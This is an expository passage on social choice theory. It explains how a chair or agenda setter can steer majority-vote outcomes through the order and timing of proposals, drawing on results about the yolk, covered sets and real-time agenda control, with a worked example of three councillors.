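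She also puts the existing policy into the first vote. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts it into the last one, so any new policy must beat it head to head, whatever the chair does earlier. The policy (−4.8, 14.1) would lose that vote three to none. Under this rule, the chair can do no better than offer her favourite among the policies that beat the existing one, as a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. This puts her in the same position as Romer and Rosenthal's setter, except that she has two issues to work with.

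The chair's method also requires councillors to act on very small differences. In the opening vote, Ann and Ben abandon the current plan for an improvement of less than 1%. The chair could offer them more, but no proposal brings policy more than 0.77 closer to two councillors at once. If all three refused to change policy for a gain of less than 0.8, no proposal could defeat the current plan.

In a large group, a much lower threshold is enough. Tovey assumes that voters support a change only if it is better than the current policy by some fixed amount, which may reflect the burden of switching or an inability to notice small differences. However small the amount, the chance that some policy is unbeatable approaches 100% as the group grows. The proof requires a "centred" distribution of voters, such as a bell-shaped one, where every line through a certain point has half the distribution on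 each side.

Finally, the theorem depends on bare majority rule. Grofman and Feld (1992), in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice*, explain that when there are two issues and a change needs more than two-thirds of the votes, there is always at least one policy that cannot be beaten. With three issues, the threshold must be above three-quarters to guarantee this. If the three councillors had to agree unanimously to any change, no policy inside their triangle could be beaten, including the original plan.

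### The yolk

Even a chair with every advantage faces a limit, which depends on how close the voters come to having a Condorcet winner. McKelvey and two colleagues devised a measure of this closeness in 1984, and he later named it the "yolk".

A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If there is a Condorcet winner, all the median lines pass through it, and the yolk is that point. Otherwise, the yolk's centre is a kind of two-dimensional median, and its radius, *r*, measures how far the voters are from having a Condorcet winner. With three voters, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by their ideal points. For Ann, Ben and Cara, it is centred on the original plan and has a radius of 2.89.

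The yolk limits the setter because a policy *x* beats every policy *y* for which |*y*| > |*x*| + 2*r*, where |*x*| and |*y*| are the policies' distances from the yolk's centre.

1. Draw the line that cuts the segment between *x* and *y* in half at a right angle. Voters on *x*'s side of this dividing line are closer to *x* and vote for it.
2. The distance from the yolk's centre to the dividing line is (|*y*|² − |*x*|²) / 2*D*, where *D* is the distance between *x* and *y*.
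3. *D* is at most |*x*| + |*y*|, so the dividing line is at least (|*y*| − |*x*|)/2 from the centre. That is more than *r*, so the whole yolk lies on *x*'s side.
4. One median line runs parallel to the dividing line. Like every median line, it crosses or touches the yolk, so it is also on *x*'s side. If the number of voters is odd, a majority of them are on the median line or beyond it, and *x* wins.

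A setter can therefore move policy outward by at most 2*r* per vote. Grofman and Feld express this as a minimum agenda length: it takes at least *h*/(2*r*) votes to end up a distance *h* further from the centre. The policy (−4.8, 14.1) is 14.89 from the centre of the triangle, and 2*r* is 5.77, so getting there takes at least 2.6 votes. The number of votes must be whole, so the chair's path of three votes is as short as possible.

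The real limit is often tighter. Two votes could in principle take policy just under 4*r* from the centre, but Feld and colleagues note that in an equilateral triangle this takes at least three votes. To get near the maximum, the setter has to move policy to the far side of the yolk with each proposal, and each move is longer than the last. The chair's three proposals are 5.7, 11.3 and 22.6 away from the policies they replace.

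Many groups would not tolerate such jumps, and some have rules or customs against proposals too far from current policy. Feld and colleagues work out what happens when the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal can be more than 6 units from the current policy.

| Distance of current policy from the centre | Furthest distance after one vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 6.08 | 1.08 |
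| 10 | 10.58 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 30.20 | 0.20 |

Without the restriction, the upper limit on the gain would be 2 in every row. With it, the setter makes less and less progress because a growing share of nearby policies would lose to the current one. Feld and colleagues suspect that with two issues the restriction would eventually stop outward movement, but they did not prove it.

Moving inward is much easier. The restriction allows a full 6 units per vote in that direction, so a group 30 units from the centre could return to it in five votes. Without the restriction, one vote can move any policy outside the yolk to somewhere inside it, or to the exact centre if the policy is more than 2*r away. Two votes can replace any policy with any other that is closer to the centre. These results hold whatever the size of the yolk, whereas outward moves get harder as it shrinks.

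This is why Feld and colleagues expect plausible agendas to end in the central area of the space. Outcomes also tend towards the centre when nobody controls the agenda. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1988), in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting*, cite a result that if proposals come up at random under most reasonable procedures, the likely outcomes are concentrated within 4*r* of the centre. The chaos theorem therefore matters most when one person controls the proposals. Even then, if that person must announce the agenda in advance and voters look ahead, the outcome can't be more than 4*r* further from the centre than the default, however long the agenda is.

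### How large is the yolk?

All of these limits are multiples of *r*, so they restrict the outcome little if the yolk is large compared with the differences between voters. Feld, Grofman and Miller showed in 1988 that with two issues the yolk's radius is at most half that of the smallest circle containing every ideal point. It reaches half only when all the ideal points are at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Ann, Ben and Cara therefore give a setter as much room as any voters with the same spread of opinion could.

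The yolk can be far smaller when there are more voters. Grofman and Feld illustrate this with nine voters spaced evenly around a circle. With *n* voters spaced this way, the yolk's radius is the circle's radius multiplied by sin(90°/*n*). The figures below use the circle through the ideal points of Ann, Ben and Cara, and a target 14.89 from its centre, as far out as the policy the chair reached.

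| Evenly spaced voters | Yolk radius | Minimum votes to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.89 | 3 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 25 | 0.36 | 21 |
| 101 | 0.09 | 83 |

No row has a Condorcet winner, so McKelvey's theorem applies to every row and a path to the target always exists. But a chair with 101 voters would need at least 83 consecutive votes, all planned with exact knowledge of every voter's preferences.

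Evenly spaced voters are artificial, so several researchers have simulated voters scattered at random. *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* (Miller and Godfrey, 2008) collects their results. For voters spread over a 10 × 10 square, David Koehler found an average yolk radius of 0.66 with 25 voters and 0.44 with 75. Simon Hug used the same program for groups of 701 to 1,001 voters and found an average of about 0.175. In a legislature of that size, moving policy 5 units outward would take at least 15 votes. Miller and Godfrey's own simulations also show the average radius shrinking as voters are added, once there are more than about seven.

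Part of the reason is that new voters often balance one another. Feld, Grofman and Miller proved in 1988 that the yolk can't grow when two voters join and the line between their ideal points crosses it. If the newcomers are on opposite sides of a median line, it remains a median line. If they are on the same side, the median line in that direction may shift towards them, but no further than the nearer of the two, so it still crosses the old yolk.

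More generally, a small random sample of voters has only an approximate centre, a region that shrinks as the sample grows. Miller and Godfrey credit Tovey with proving that the region's expected radius approaches zero as voters are added, but only if the voters come from a centred distribution.

Real legislators tend to cluster in parties, which can keep the yolk large however many members there are. Suppose a legislature has 99 members in three disciplined parties of 33, whose positions are the ideal points of Ann, Ben and Cara. The yolk is then the same size as it was for the three councillors. A chair could take the legislature from (5, 2.89) to (−4.8, 14.1) with the same three proposals, each passing by 66 votes to 33.

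## How does the order of votes pick the winner from a fixed list?

McKelvey's setter can invent a new policy whenever she needs one. Many chairs instead work from a fixed list in which every option gets a turn, and they control only the order. How much this lets them influence the outcome depends on the voting procedure and on whether members anticipate later votes.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have four projects to choose from, including the unheated pool, which each ranks immediately below the heated one.

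| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | library | park | heated pool |
| Second choice | park | heated pool | unheated pool |
| Third choice | heated pool | unheated pool | library |
| Fourth choice | unheated pool | library | park |

The library beats the park, the park beats both pools, and both pools beat the library. The heated pool also beats the unheated one. Every project loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner.

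### Both procedures on the same rankings

The amendment procedure matches options in pairs. The successive procedure puts them to a vote one at a time until one gets a majority, and if all the others fail, the last option wins.

Leave out the unheated pool for now and take the order library, park, heated pool. Under the amendment procedure, sincere councillors choose the library over the park and then the heated pool over the library. Sophisticated councillors work backwards from the final vote:

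1. If the library survives the first vote, the heated pool will beat it. If the park survives, it will beat the heated pool.
2. The first vote is therefore really a choice between the heated pool and the park.
3. Ann and Ben prefer the park to the heated pool, so both vote for the park in the first round, even though Ann's favourite is the library. The park then wins the final vote.

The meaning of sincere voting is less obvious under the successive procedure, because if the library fails, later votes decide the outcome. Bredereck and colleagues assume that a sincere member votes yes only if she prefers the current option to every option still to come. With the same order, only Ann votes for the library, and the park then passes with her vote and Ben's. Sophisticated councillors foresee that the park will pass if the library fails. Ann and Cara prefer the library to the park, so they vote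 for the library and it passes on the first vote.

With the unheated pool back on the list, there are 24 possible orders. The table shows how many of them lead to each project.

| Winner | Amendment, sincere | Amendment, sophisticated | Successive, sincere | Successive, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Park | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Heated pool | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Unheated pool | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

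Only sophisticated voters under the amendment procedure always avoid the unheated pool. In this example, the chair can still make any of the other three projects win just by choosing which project goes last. The heated pool wins if the library is last, the library wins if the park is last, and the park wins if either pool is last.

### Voting trees

The theory of sophisticated voting comes from Robin Farquharson's 1969 book *Theory of Voting*. Barberà and Gerber's *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (2017) traces the observation that the order of votes matters to a letter Pliny the Younger wrote in AD 105, which Farquharson used extensively.

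The theory represents a procedure as a tree. Each branching point is a vote with two possible results, and each end point is an outcome. A voter's strategy is a plan for how to vote at every branching point.

Ordinary equilibrium analysis doesn't help much here. If all three councillors plan to vote for the unheated pool at every opportunity, their plans form an equilibrium whatever they want, because none of them can change the result alone. Farquharson instead eliminates bad plans. In a final vote, supporting the outcome you like less can never help you, so members discard every plan that includes such a vote. Everyone can then predict the final votes, so each vote before them becomes a choice between two known outcomes, and the same argument applies. If members have strict rankings and know one another's rankings, repeating the argument back to the first vote leaves a single outcome.

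For a list *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, let *O* be the outcome that sophisticated voters reach. The calculation then takes a simple form for each procedure:

- Amendment: *O*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) is whichever of *O*(*x*₁, *x*₃, …) and *O*(*x*₂, *x*₃, …) a majority prefers.
- Successive: *O*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) is whichever of *x*₁ and *O*(*x*₂, *x*₃, …) a majority prefers.

The formula for the successive procedure is equivalent to a series of pairwise votes that starts at the end of the list. Sophisticated voters under this procedure therefore reach the same outcome as sincere voters under the amendment procedure with the list reversed, which is why the two columns in the table match.

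*Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting* (Miller, 1977) showed that, in both of these cases, the options a chair can reach are those in the "top cycle". An option is in the top cycle if a chain of options, each beating the next, leads from it to every other option. All four projects are in it here. The unheated pool loses to the park, for example, but it beats the library, which beats the park.

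### Covered options

Sophisticated voters under the amendment procedure restrict the chair more, and Miller explained why in 1980 with the idea of covering. Option A covers option B if A beats B and also beats everything that B beats. The heated pool covers the unheated pool because it beats both the unheated pool and the library, the only project the unheated pool beats. The uncovered set contains the options that no other option covers, which here are the library, the park and the heated pool.

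If everybody prefers one option to another, the first covers the second, so the uncovered set contains no Pareto-dominated options. But an option can also cover another that some members prefer to it.

A method that the American political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast published in 1984 shows why a covered option can't win. It starts a new list with the last option in the voting order, then works backwards, adding each option that beats everything already on the list. The last option added is the sophisticated outcome. If the order is library, park, heated pool, the list starts with the heated pool. The park beats the heated pool and goes on the list. The library loses to the heated pool and stays off, so the park wins.

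The unheated pool cannot be the last addition. If it were, it would beat everything else in the notes, and so would the heated pool, which also beats the unheated pool. The heated pool would therefore have been added when its turn came. If its turn came before the unheated pool's, the unheated pool could not have been added, because it loses to the heated pool. If its turn came after, the unheated pool would not be the last addition.

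An uncovered option may still be unable to win under any voting order. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, gives an example with six uncovered options, only five of which can win. Three of the options that beat the sixth would each stop it from winning unless blocked by a helper, an option that loses to the sixth but beats the rival. Each of the three must be blocked by a different helper, and the helpers beat one another in a cycle, so no voting order lets the chair use all of them.

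Banks also proves that when voters are sophisticated and there is no Condorcet winner, at least three options can win, depending on the agenda the chair sets. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton find that the same set of options can win under the amendment procedure when the agenda is itself determined in equilibrium.

### A setter who announces the agenda in advance

Shepsle and Weingast studied a setter who starts from a default and announces all her proposals in order before any voting. They found that if voters are sophisticated, she can reach only options that the default does not cover.

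Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, illustrate this with the same rankings as the councillors'. Suppose the default is the heated pool and the chair ranks the options unheated pool, library, park, heated pool. If the councillors are sincere, she proposes the park, then the library, then the unheated pool. Each beats the one before, so she gets her first choice. If they are sophisticated, she cannot get the unheated pool because the heated pool covers it.

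She can still get the library, although a majority prefers the default. She announces a vote between the heated pool and the library, followed by a vote between the winner and the park. In the second vote, the park would beat the heated pool but lose to the library. Ann and Cara prefer the library to the park, so they vote for the library in the first round.

The park serves as a threat here, and the setter can use the same method to pass any option that the default does not cover. Such an option either beats the default or beats some third option that beats the default. In the first case, she needs only one proposal. In the second, she proposes the option she wants and then the third option.

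The limit is strict because it allows only two steps, while a setter with sincere voters can use any number. In the spatial model, two steps can move the outcome at most 4*r* farther from the centre, where *r* is the radius of the yolk. For the three councillors setting library and road spending, 4*r* is about 11.5, so the chair can't move them from the central plan to the policy she reached when they voted sincerely, which is 14.89 from the centre. With 101 evenly spaced voters, the limit is about 0.36.

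The position of the default also matters. In the library example, the default is in the first vote. If it came last, as it normally does in Anglo-American procedure, the library would lose to the heated pool, and the best outcome the chair could get would be the park. Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, concluded more generally that knowing only which options beat which reveals little about an institution that uses majority rule.

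The result also assumes that the setter keeps to her announced agenda. Ali and colleagues show that in many settings she can do much better if she chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote.

### Which procedure gives the setter more power?

The successive procedure can select the unheated pool even if the councillors look ahead. Suppose the heated pool is again the default and the chair lists the projects in the order unheated pool, library, park, heated pool. If voting reaches the park, the park passes because Ann and Ben prefer it to the heated pool. If voting reaches the library, the library passes because Ann and Cara prefer it to the park. The first vote is therefore a choice between the unheated pool and the library, and Ben and Cara vote for the unheated pool. It wins even though all three councillors prefer the heated pool.

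Barberà and Gerber use the same rankings to show that the successive procedure can let a setter choose among more winners than the amendment procedure. Any option that can win the amendment procedure under some order of votes can also win the successive procedure under some order. Duncan Black and Miller had established this for simple majority voting, and Barberà and Gerber extended it to every voting threshold.

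Under the successive procedure, a chair who puts her favourite option first needs it to beat only the outcome that the remaining options would produce, and she can order those options to make that outcome weak. Under the amendment procedure, her favourite must stay in while other options drop out, so it must also beat the outcome that each later part of the list would produce by itself.

When there is a Condorcet winner, sophisticated voters choose it under both procedures, whatever the order. Under sincere voting, a Condorcet winner near the start of a successive list can lose, as the park did in the earlier case where Cara ranked the library last. In that case, councillors who look ahead realize that the pool will win if the park fails, so Ann joins Ben in voting for the park.

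A higher threshold does not always reduce the chair's power. Suppose the list contains only the library, the park and the heated pool, and an earlier option beats a later one only by unanimous vote. No project can get all three votes against another, so the last one always wins. The chair can therefore get any of the three by putting it last. Unanimity limits the chair's power only if someone else decides which option wins when the vote isn't unanimous.

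According to Barberà and Gerber, simple majority voting leaves the setter powerless for at least as wide a range of preferences as any other threshold. To win whatever the order, an option must get enough votes to beat each rival, which is easier with a low threshold, and no rival may get enough votes to beat it, which is easier to ensure with a high one. A simple majority balances these requirements. But when the setter has some power, no threshold is always best at limiting it, and in some cases a threshold below half limits it most.

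Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, describes a stricter alternative, the "full-amendment" procedure, which selects the first option on the list that beats every option after it. For any given list and sincere voters, its winner either matches the winner under the standard procedures or beats it in a majority vote.

Many legislatures follow neither textbook procedure exactly. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz note that the theory behind the limits on setters assumes amendment agendas, while agendas in the US Congress often take other forms. When they allowed for every type of agenda that common parliamentary practice permits, they found that agendas had more influence, even over strategic voters. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) cites several surveys and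 case studies on the point and calls it "troubling" that real agendas can produce outcomes the two standard models don't predict. The uncovered set is therefore a limit on amendment agendas, and a setter who can choose the form of the votes may escape it.

### How hard is it to find a winning order?

A list of 20 options has about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, too many for a chair to try. But if voters are sincere and she knows their rankings, she can use fast methods from Bredereck and colleagues that either find an order that makes her favourite win or prove that none exists.

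For the successive procedure, the chair builds the list from the back:

1. Put the favourite last.
2. Look for an option that would fail if it came immediately before the options already placed, because no majority prefers it to all of them. Put it there.
3. Repeat until every option has a place. If options remain but each would pass in the next position, no order works.

To get the unheated pool, the chair puts it last and works backwards. The library can go just before it, since only Ann prefers the library to the unheated pool. The park can go before the library, since only Ben prefers it to both of those projects. The heated pool can go first, since only Cara prefers it to the other three. Councillors who vote sincerely then reject the first three projects in turn, leaving the unheated pool. With *n* voters and *m* options, the number of steps needed to find an order this way grows in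 proportion to *n* × *m*².

Under the amendment procedure, the chair can make her favourite win only if it is in the top cycle. The options in a top cycle can always be arranged in a ring where each beats the next. The chair starts with the option that beats her favourite in the ring, follows it with the option that beats that one, and continues until she reaches her favourite. Each new option beats the one before, so her favourite, which comes last in the top cycle, wins. Any options outside the top cycle can follow, since they lose to it. For the unheated pool, this gives the same order as before.

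A chair rarely knows every voter's full ranking, and the gaps make the problem much harder. Bredereck and colleagues ask whether an option could still win under at least one way of filling the gaps. This question is NP-complete under both the amendment and successive procedures, even when the order is fixed, so no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Determining whether an option is certain to win is also hard under the amendment procedure, but easy under the successive one. When votes carry different weights, as they do when parties vote as blocs, determining whether an option could win is hard even with only three options.

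### A test on real rankings

Bredereck and colleagues then looked at how often a chair could succeed. They used PrefLib, a library of real preference data donated by research groups, which held 314 sets of complete rankings in 2015. They took the 135 sets with an odd number of voters, from 5 to 14,081. For each set, they used their methods to count how many options could win under some order. Some option must win whatever the order, so they left one winner out of the count and calculated what share of the other options could win. The table shows the averages.

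| | Amendment | Successive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 options (108 sets) | 0.0% | 15.7% |
| 7 or more options (27 sets) | 3.5% | 8.1% |

The zero means that all 108 sets with short lists had a Condorcet winner. At least three options could have won in any set without one, so a single such set would have raised the average to 0.6% or more. The 15.7% reflects sincere voters who miss a Condorcet winner under the successive procedure. Sophisticated voters would have chosen the Condorcet winner under either procedure, so the order could not have changed their choice in any of the 108 sets.

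Bredereck and colleagues conclude that agenda control is typically impossible, and they recommend that parliaments using the successive procedure switch to the amendment procedure. The evidence is thinner for long lists, which give a chair more possible orders to choose from, because it rests on 27 sets of rankings. The rankings came without agendas, so the test measures whether a chair could have changed the result by reordering the votes, not whether any chair did. The test also keeps the menu fixed.

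They also used all 314 sets to test how many like-minded voters someone would have to add to change the winner. With up to eight options, electing the rival that needed the fewest added voters took about 22% more voters under the amendment procedure and 26% more under the successive one. With nine or more options, it took about 39% more under both.

Yang studies how hard it is for a controller to compute which voters or options to add or remove, with the order fixed, to make a favourite win or to stop a particular option from winning. The options to add or remove can be found quickly under the amendment procedure, but finding them is generally hard under the successive procedure. This reverses the usual ranking, in which the amendment procedure is more resistant. Making a favourite win by removing voters is hard under both.

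Under the amendment procedure with sincere voters, the first option on the agenda must beat every other option to win, so adding options can never help it.

Computational difficulty is weak protection. Yang notes that researchers in several experiments quickly solved supposedly hard election problems on practical examples. Most committees also vote on far fewer options than appear in the examples that make these problems hard.

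## What if the setter can adapt each proposal to the last vote?

A chair who announces her whole agenda in advance has to follow it however the votes go. In practice, a chair can often wait for one result before deciding what to propose next. Ali and colleagues call this real-time agenda control and find that it can make the chair almost a dictator, even when voters look ahead.

Their model starts with a default policy and runs for a fixed number of rounds known to everyone. In each round, the setter proposes a policy, and an odd number of voters choose by majority between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the policy that survives the last round takes effect. The setter has no vote, and all preferences are common knowledge.

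This freedom may not help the setter. She can adapt each proposal to the last vote, but she can no longer commit to an agenda. When she got the library with a fixed agenda, Ann voted for it because she knew the setter would propose the park next. If the setter had been free to choose, she would have proposed the unheated pool after the library, and Ann would not have trusted her to propose the park.

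### Three rounds on four projects

The councillors rank the four projects as before, and the table adds the chair's ranking. (Ali and colleagues call the unheated pool, the library, the park and the heated pool *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*.)

| | Chair | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | unheated pool | library | park | heated pool |
| Second choice | library | park | heated pool | unheated pool |
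| Third choice | park | heated pool | unheated pool | library |
| Fourth choice | heated pool | unheated pool | library | park |

The default is the heated pool, which all three councillors prefer to the unheated one. If the agenda is fixed and the councillors look ahead, the best the chair can get is the library. If she has three rounds and can adapt each proposal to the last vote, she gets the unheated pool.

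The explanation starts with the last round, when the chair will propose her favorite among the projects that beat the default. She will propose the park if the default is the heated pool, the library if it is the park, and the unheated pool if it is the library. Everyone can predict this, so they can also predict the round before. The table shows where the process ends from each starting point.

| Project in place | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
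|---|---|---|---|
| Heated pool | park | library | unheated pool |
| Park | library | unheated pool | unheated pool |
| Library | unheated pool | unheated pool | unheated pool |
| Unheated pool | unheated pool | unheated pool | unheated pool |

The chair proposes the park, then the library, then the unheated pool:

1. If the park beats the heated pool, the council will end up with the unheated pool. If it loses, the council will end up with the library. Ben and Cara prefer the unheated pool to the library, so they vote for the park, although Cara ranks it last. Ann likes the park better than the heated pool but votes against it.
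2. If the library beats the park, the unheated pool comes next. If it loses, the chair will propose it again in the last round and it will pass. Ben and Cara vote for the library, although it is Ben's last choice and the park is his first.
3. Ben and Cara vote for the unheated pool over the library.

Short-sighted councillors would have passed the same three proposals, with a different pair in the majority each time. Here the same pair passes all three, because each vote is in effect a choice between the unheated pool and the library. The chair could even propose the unheated pool in the first round, and Ben and Cara would vote for it over a heated pool they both prefer, because rejecting it leads to the library.

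The councillors can't keep the heated pool, because in the last round Ann and Ben would vote to replace it with the park.

### Manipulability

The same reasoning works for any finite list of policies that everyone ranks without ties. The setter's favourite improvement on a default is the policy she likes best among those that beat it, or the default itself if she likes none of them better. With one round, she gets her favourite improvement on the default. With two, voters know that rejecting her first proposal leads to that policy, so she can get her favourite improvement on that policy instead. Each extra round adds one more step, and Ali and colleagues prove that every equilibrium leads to the same outcome.

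The steps stop when they reach a policy that the setter cannot improve on with majority support. A choice problem is manipulable if, for every policy except her favourite, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. By the main theorem, the setter gets her favourite from any default, given enough rounds, if and only if the problem is manipulable. If the list of policies is finite, one round fewer than the number of policies is always enough, since each step moves to a policy she ranks higher.

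A second example shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose opinion shifts so that the library beats every other project and the unheated pool beats the park, while the park still beats the heated pool, which is still the default. In the last round, the chair will now propose the library, which is the best project she can pass. Only the unheated pool would suit her better, and it loses to the library, so she ends up with the library however many rounds she has.

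In this case she would do better with a fixed agenda. She could commit to a vote on the unheated pool and then one on the park, leaving out the library. If councillors rejected the unheated pool, they would get the park, which a majority likes less, so the unheated pool would pass. Without a binding agenda, the threat of the park fails because everybody knows she would rather propose the library.

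A setter may well be unable to manipulate the outcome when the list of alternatives is short. If the status quo is a Condorcet winner, the setter cannot replace it, however many rounds of voting there are. Every short list in Bredereck and colleagues' test had a Condorcet winner.

### One, two and three issues

A setter who controls a single budget gains nothing from extra rounds. Once the library director has used a default of 0 to get a budget of 80, no majority will accept more. A setter cannot improve on any policy between the median voter's ideal and her own. With two issues, the problem is never manipulable if the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points.

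With three or more issues, it almost always is. For three issues and voters who judge policies by distance, Ali and colleagues need only assume that no four ideal points, counting the setter's, lie in the same plane. (With more issues, the same must hold for any three of them.) The proof finds an improvement on any policy other than the setter's ideal:

1. Take the plane that passes through the current policy at right angles to the direction of the setter's ideal. A small step within this plane costs her almost nothing, because she is moving sideways.
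2. Each voter has a favourite point in the plane. Draw a line in it through the current policy. At most two voters' favourite points lie on the line, so one side of it contains those of at least (*n* − 1)/2 of the *n* voters. A small step to that side pleases them. If they are one short of a majority, the setter can angle the step to win over a voter on the line.
3. She then adds a smaller step straight towards her ideal. It is small enough to keep the majority, but it gains her more than the sideways step cost.

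Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara set library and road spending as before, with the current plan at the centre of their triangle. The chair is happy with that plan but also wants to spend 10 units on a new town hall, which none of the councillors wants to fund. The town hall would lose three to none on its own, so the chair puts all three items into one package.

With a single round, she cuts road spending by about 2.1 units, which Ann and Ben like, and adds just under 2.8 for the town hall, which uses up almost all of their gain. With more rounds, she can also play Cara off against the other two. If she follows her favourite improvements, she gets about 4.6 units for the town hall with two rounds, 6.7 with three and 9.3 with ten. By the third round, all three councillors are worse off than they were under the original plan. Reopening two issues on which she wanted no change let her trade changes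 on them for town hall spending.

As voters' ideal points move closer together, a setter with a fixed agenda can move policy less and less far from the default, but an adaptive setter can still get as close to her ideal as she likes, given enough rounds. She may need a large number of rounds. The paper's upper bound on that number is the difference between her best and worst outcomes divided by the smallest gain she can count on per round, and that gain may be tiny.

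### Adding money

Transfers make any problem manipulable. If the current policy gives some voter more than the minimum, the setter can propose taking part of that voter's share and dividing it among herself and everyone else. Every other voter gains, so the proposal passes under any voting rule that gives no single voter a veto.

With transfers, a setter who needs *q* of *n* votes to pass a proposal gets her favourite policy within *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. With 99 voters, that is three rounds for a simple majority of 50 or a two-thirds majority of 66, five rounds if she needs 75 votes, and 99 rounds if she needs 98. The result does not hold under unanimity, because every voter then has a veto.

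For example, suppose Ann has 5 units, Ben has 3, Cara has 2 and the chair has none. With one round, the chair takes Ann's 5 and leaves Ben and Cara with what they have. With two, the chair ends up with 8 and Cara keeps her 2. With three, the chair gets all 10, because Ann and Ben know that they will end up with nothing even if they refuse the first proposal.

This last step depends on how people with nothing left to lose break ties. The chair gets everything if each voter always breaks the same tie the same way. If voters instead accept ties in the last two rounds but refuse them earlier, there is an equilibrium in which she stops at 8.

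When the policy is a set of public projects, the setter gets all of them built, even those that cost more than they are worth, and the voters pay the whole cost. Letting the setter attach transfers to proposals therefore does not make the result efficient.

### Does the procedure matter?

With a fixed agenda, the successive procedure can give a setter more power than the amendment procedure. With real-time control, Ali and colleagues find that the two lead to the same outcome, as does a third procedure in which the setter can move to adopt the current default and end the process. This result requires that, at any point, the setter be able to propose every policy provisionally or every policy as a final decision. If the council could adopt the library only provisionally and the other projects only as final decisions, the chair could do no better than the park.

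Anglo-American procedure protects voters from a fixed agenda by making the last vote a choice between the bill and the existing policy. This doesn't stop a setter who can bring several bills before a policy takes effect. Even if each bill has to beat existing law, a bill that passes becomes the law that the next one has to beat, so each bill counts as one round in the model. Legislatures do return to policies in this way. The American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were due to expire in 2010, but Congress extended them to 2012 before that date.

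### The role of the deadline

The chair got the unheated pool because everybody knew the third round was the last. Suppose instead that the council stops only when she leaves the current project in place or loses a vote. If the library is in place, she can still replace it with the unheated pool, which then stays. But if the park is in place, Ann and Ben will refuse the library because they know the unheated pool would come next, and they both prefer the park to that. So if the council starts with the heated pool, the chair proposes the park and can go no further. She gets nothing if it starts with the park, although a single round would have given her the library.

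A deadline helps the setter because it stops her from making further proposals. When she proposes the library in the last round, the council can believe that she will leave it there, which she couldn't credibly promise without a deadline.

Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, study committees whose bargaining has no fixed end. They point out that the European Union's Council of Ministers reaches more than 80% of its decisions without a final vote. In their model, a policy takes effect once every proposer has declined or failed to amend it. When there is one proposer and nobody is indifferent between policies, the policies that can last form a stable set. The proposer and a majority never both prefer one policy in the set to another, but for every policy outside the set, the proposer and a majority both prefer some policy in it. In the council example, the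 stable set consists of the unheated pool and the park. Anesi and Seidmann show that requiring more votes for a change can shrink the set, although one might expect it to grow.

Voters do better without a deadline because they have a reason to protect one another. Diermeier and Fong (2010) give an example in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* in which three legislators divide ten dollars in whole dollars. The first makes all the proposals, and the default gives them 3, 3 and 4. If the first proposal to pass is final, the proposer takes 7, leaves the second legislator with 3 and gives the third nothing. The second has no reason to object. But if the proposer is very likely to get another chance, the second legislator votes no, because once the third has nothing, the proposer could win his vote without giving him anything and take the second's 3 dollars. The proposer therefore ends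 up with 4, and the other two get 3 each.

The proposer would therefore prefer to give up the right to reconsider. Diermeier and Fong assume a finite set of policies and look mainly at equilibria without randomization. They also mention equilibria in which the proposer randomizes and eventually gets everything, but argue that these disappear if the legislature must first vote on whether to discuss a policy.

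The setter's power also depends on whether a passed proposal can be reopened. Duggan and Ma (2017), in *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games*, study a fixed proposer who can make another proposal after a rejection, but whose proposal is final once it passes. She never does worse than with a single offer, and when there are many issues, her power typically becomes extreme as voters become more patient. Once a proposal passes, voters face no later round in which a weakened colleague could become a danger to them.

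Ali and colleagues find that, for a finite list with strict rankings, more rounds never hurt the setter as long as the number is finite, and an endless process is never better for her than a single round. She may therefore gain from inventing a deadline, for instance by creating a sense of crisis or by tying her proposal to an increase in the debt ceiling. Some deadlines are real, since a legislature can't go on negotiating this year's budget next year. If transfers are possible and a proposal needs no more than two-thirds of the votes, the setter gets her favourite policy even if everybody learns the deadline only when three rounds remain.

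### How much rests on the assumptions?

The chair gets the unheated pool if all the councillors look ahead or if none of them does, but she may not get it if only some do. Suppose Cara votes sincerely, while Ann and Ben look ahead and assume that Cara looks ahead too. In the first round, all three vote down the park, Ann and Ben because passing it would lead to the unheated pool. In the second, the chair proposes the park again, and Ben and Cara vote it down. In the last round, Ann and Ben pass it. The chair ends up with her third choice, and no other proposal would have passed in the first two rounds. Cara, who voted for the heated pool every time, gets the project she likes least. Ali and colleagues suspect that the effect of partial foresight depends on its form and on whether it differs between voters.

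It also matters that the players know voters' preferences. The councillors can work out where each vote leads only because they know how the others will vote later, and the chair needs the same knowledge to choose her proposals. When a setter has to learn what voters want, they have a reason to mislead her, as in Evdokimov's model. That model has a single issue and ends at the first acceptance, so it doesn't show how much an adaptive setter with several issues would lose by not knowing preferences.

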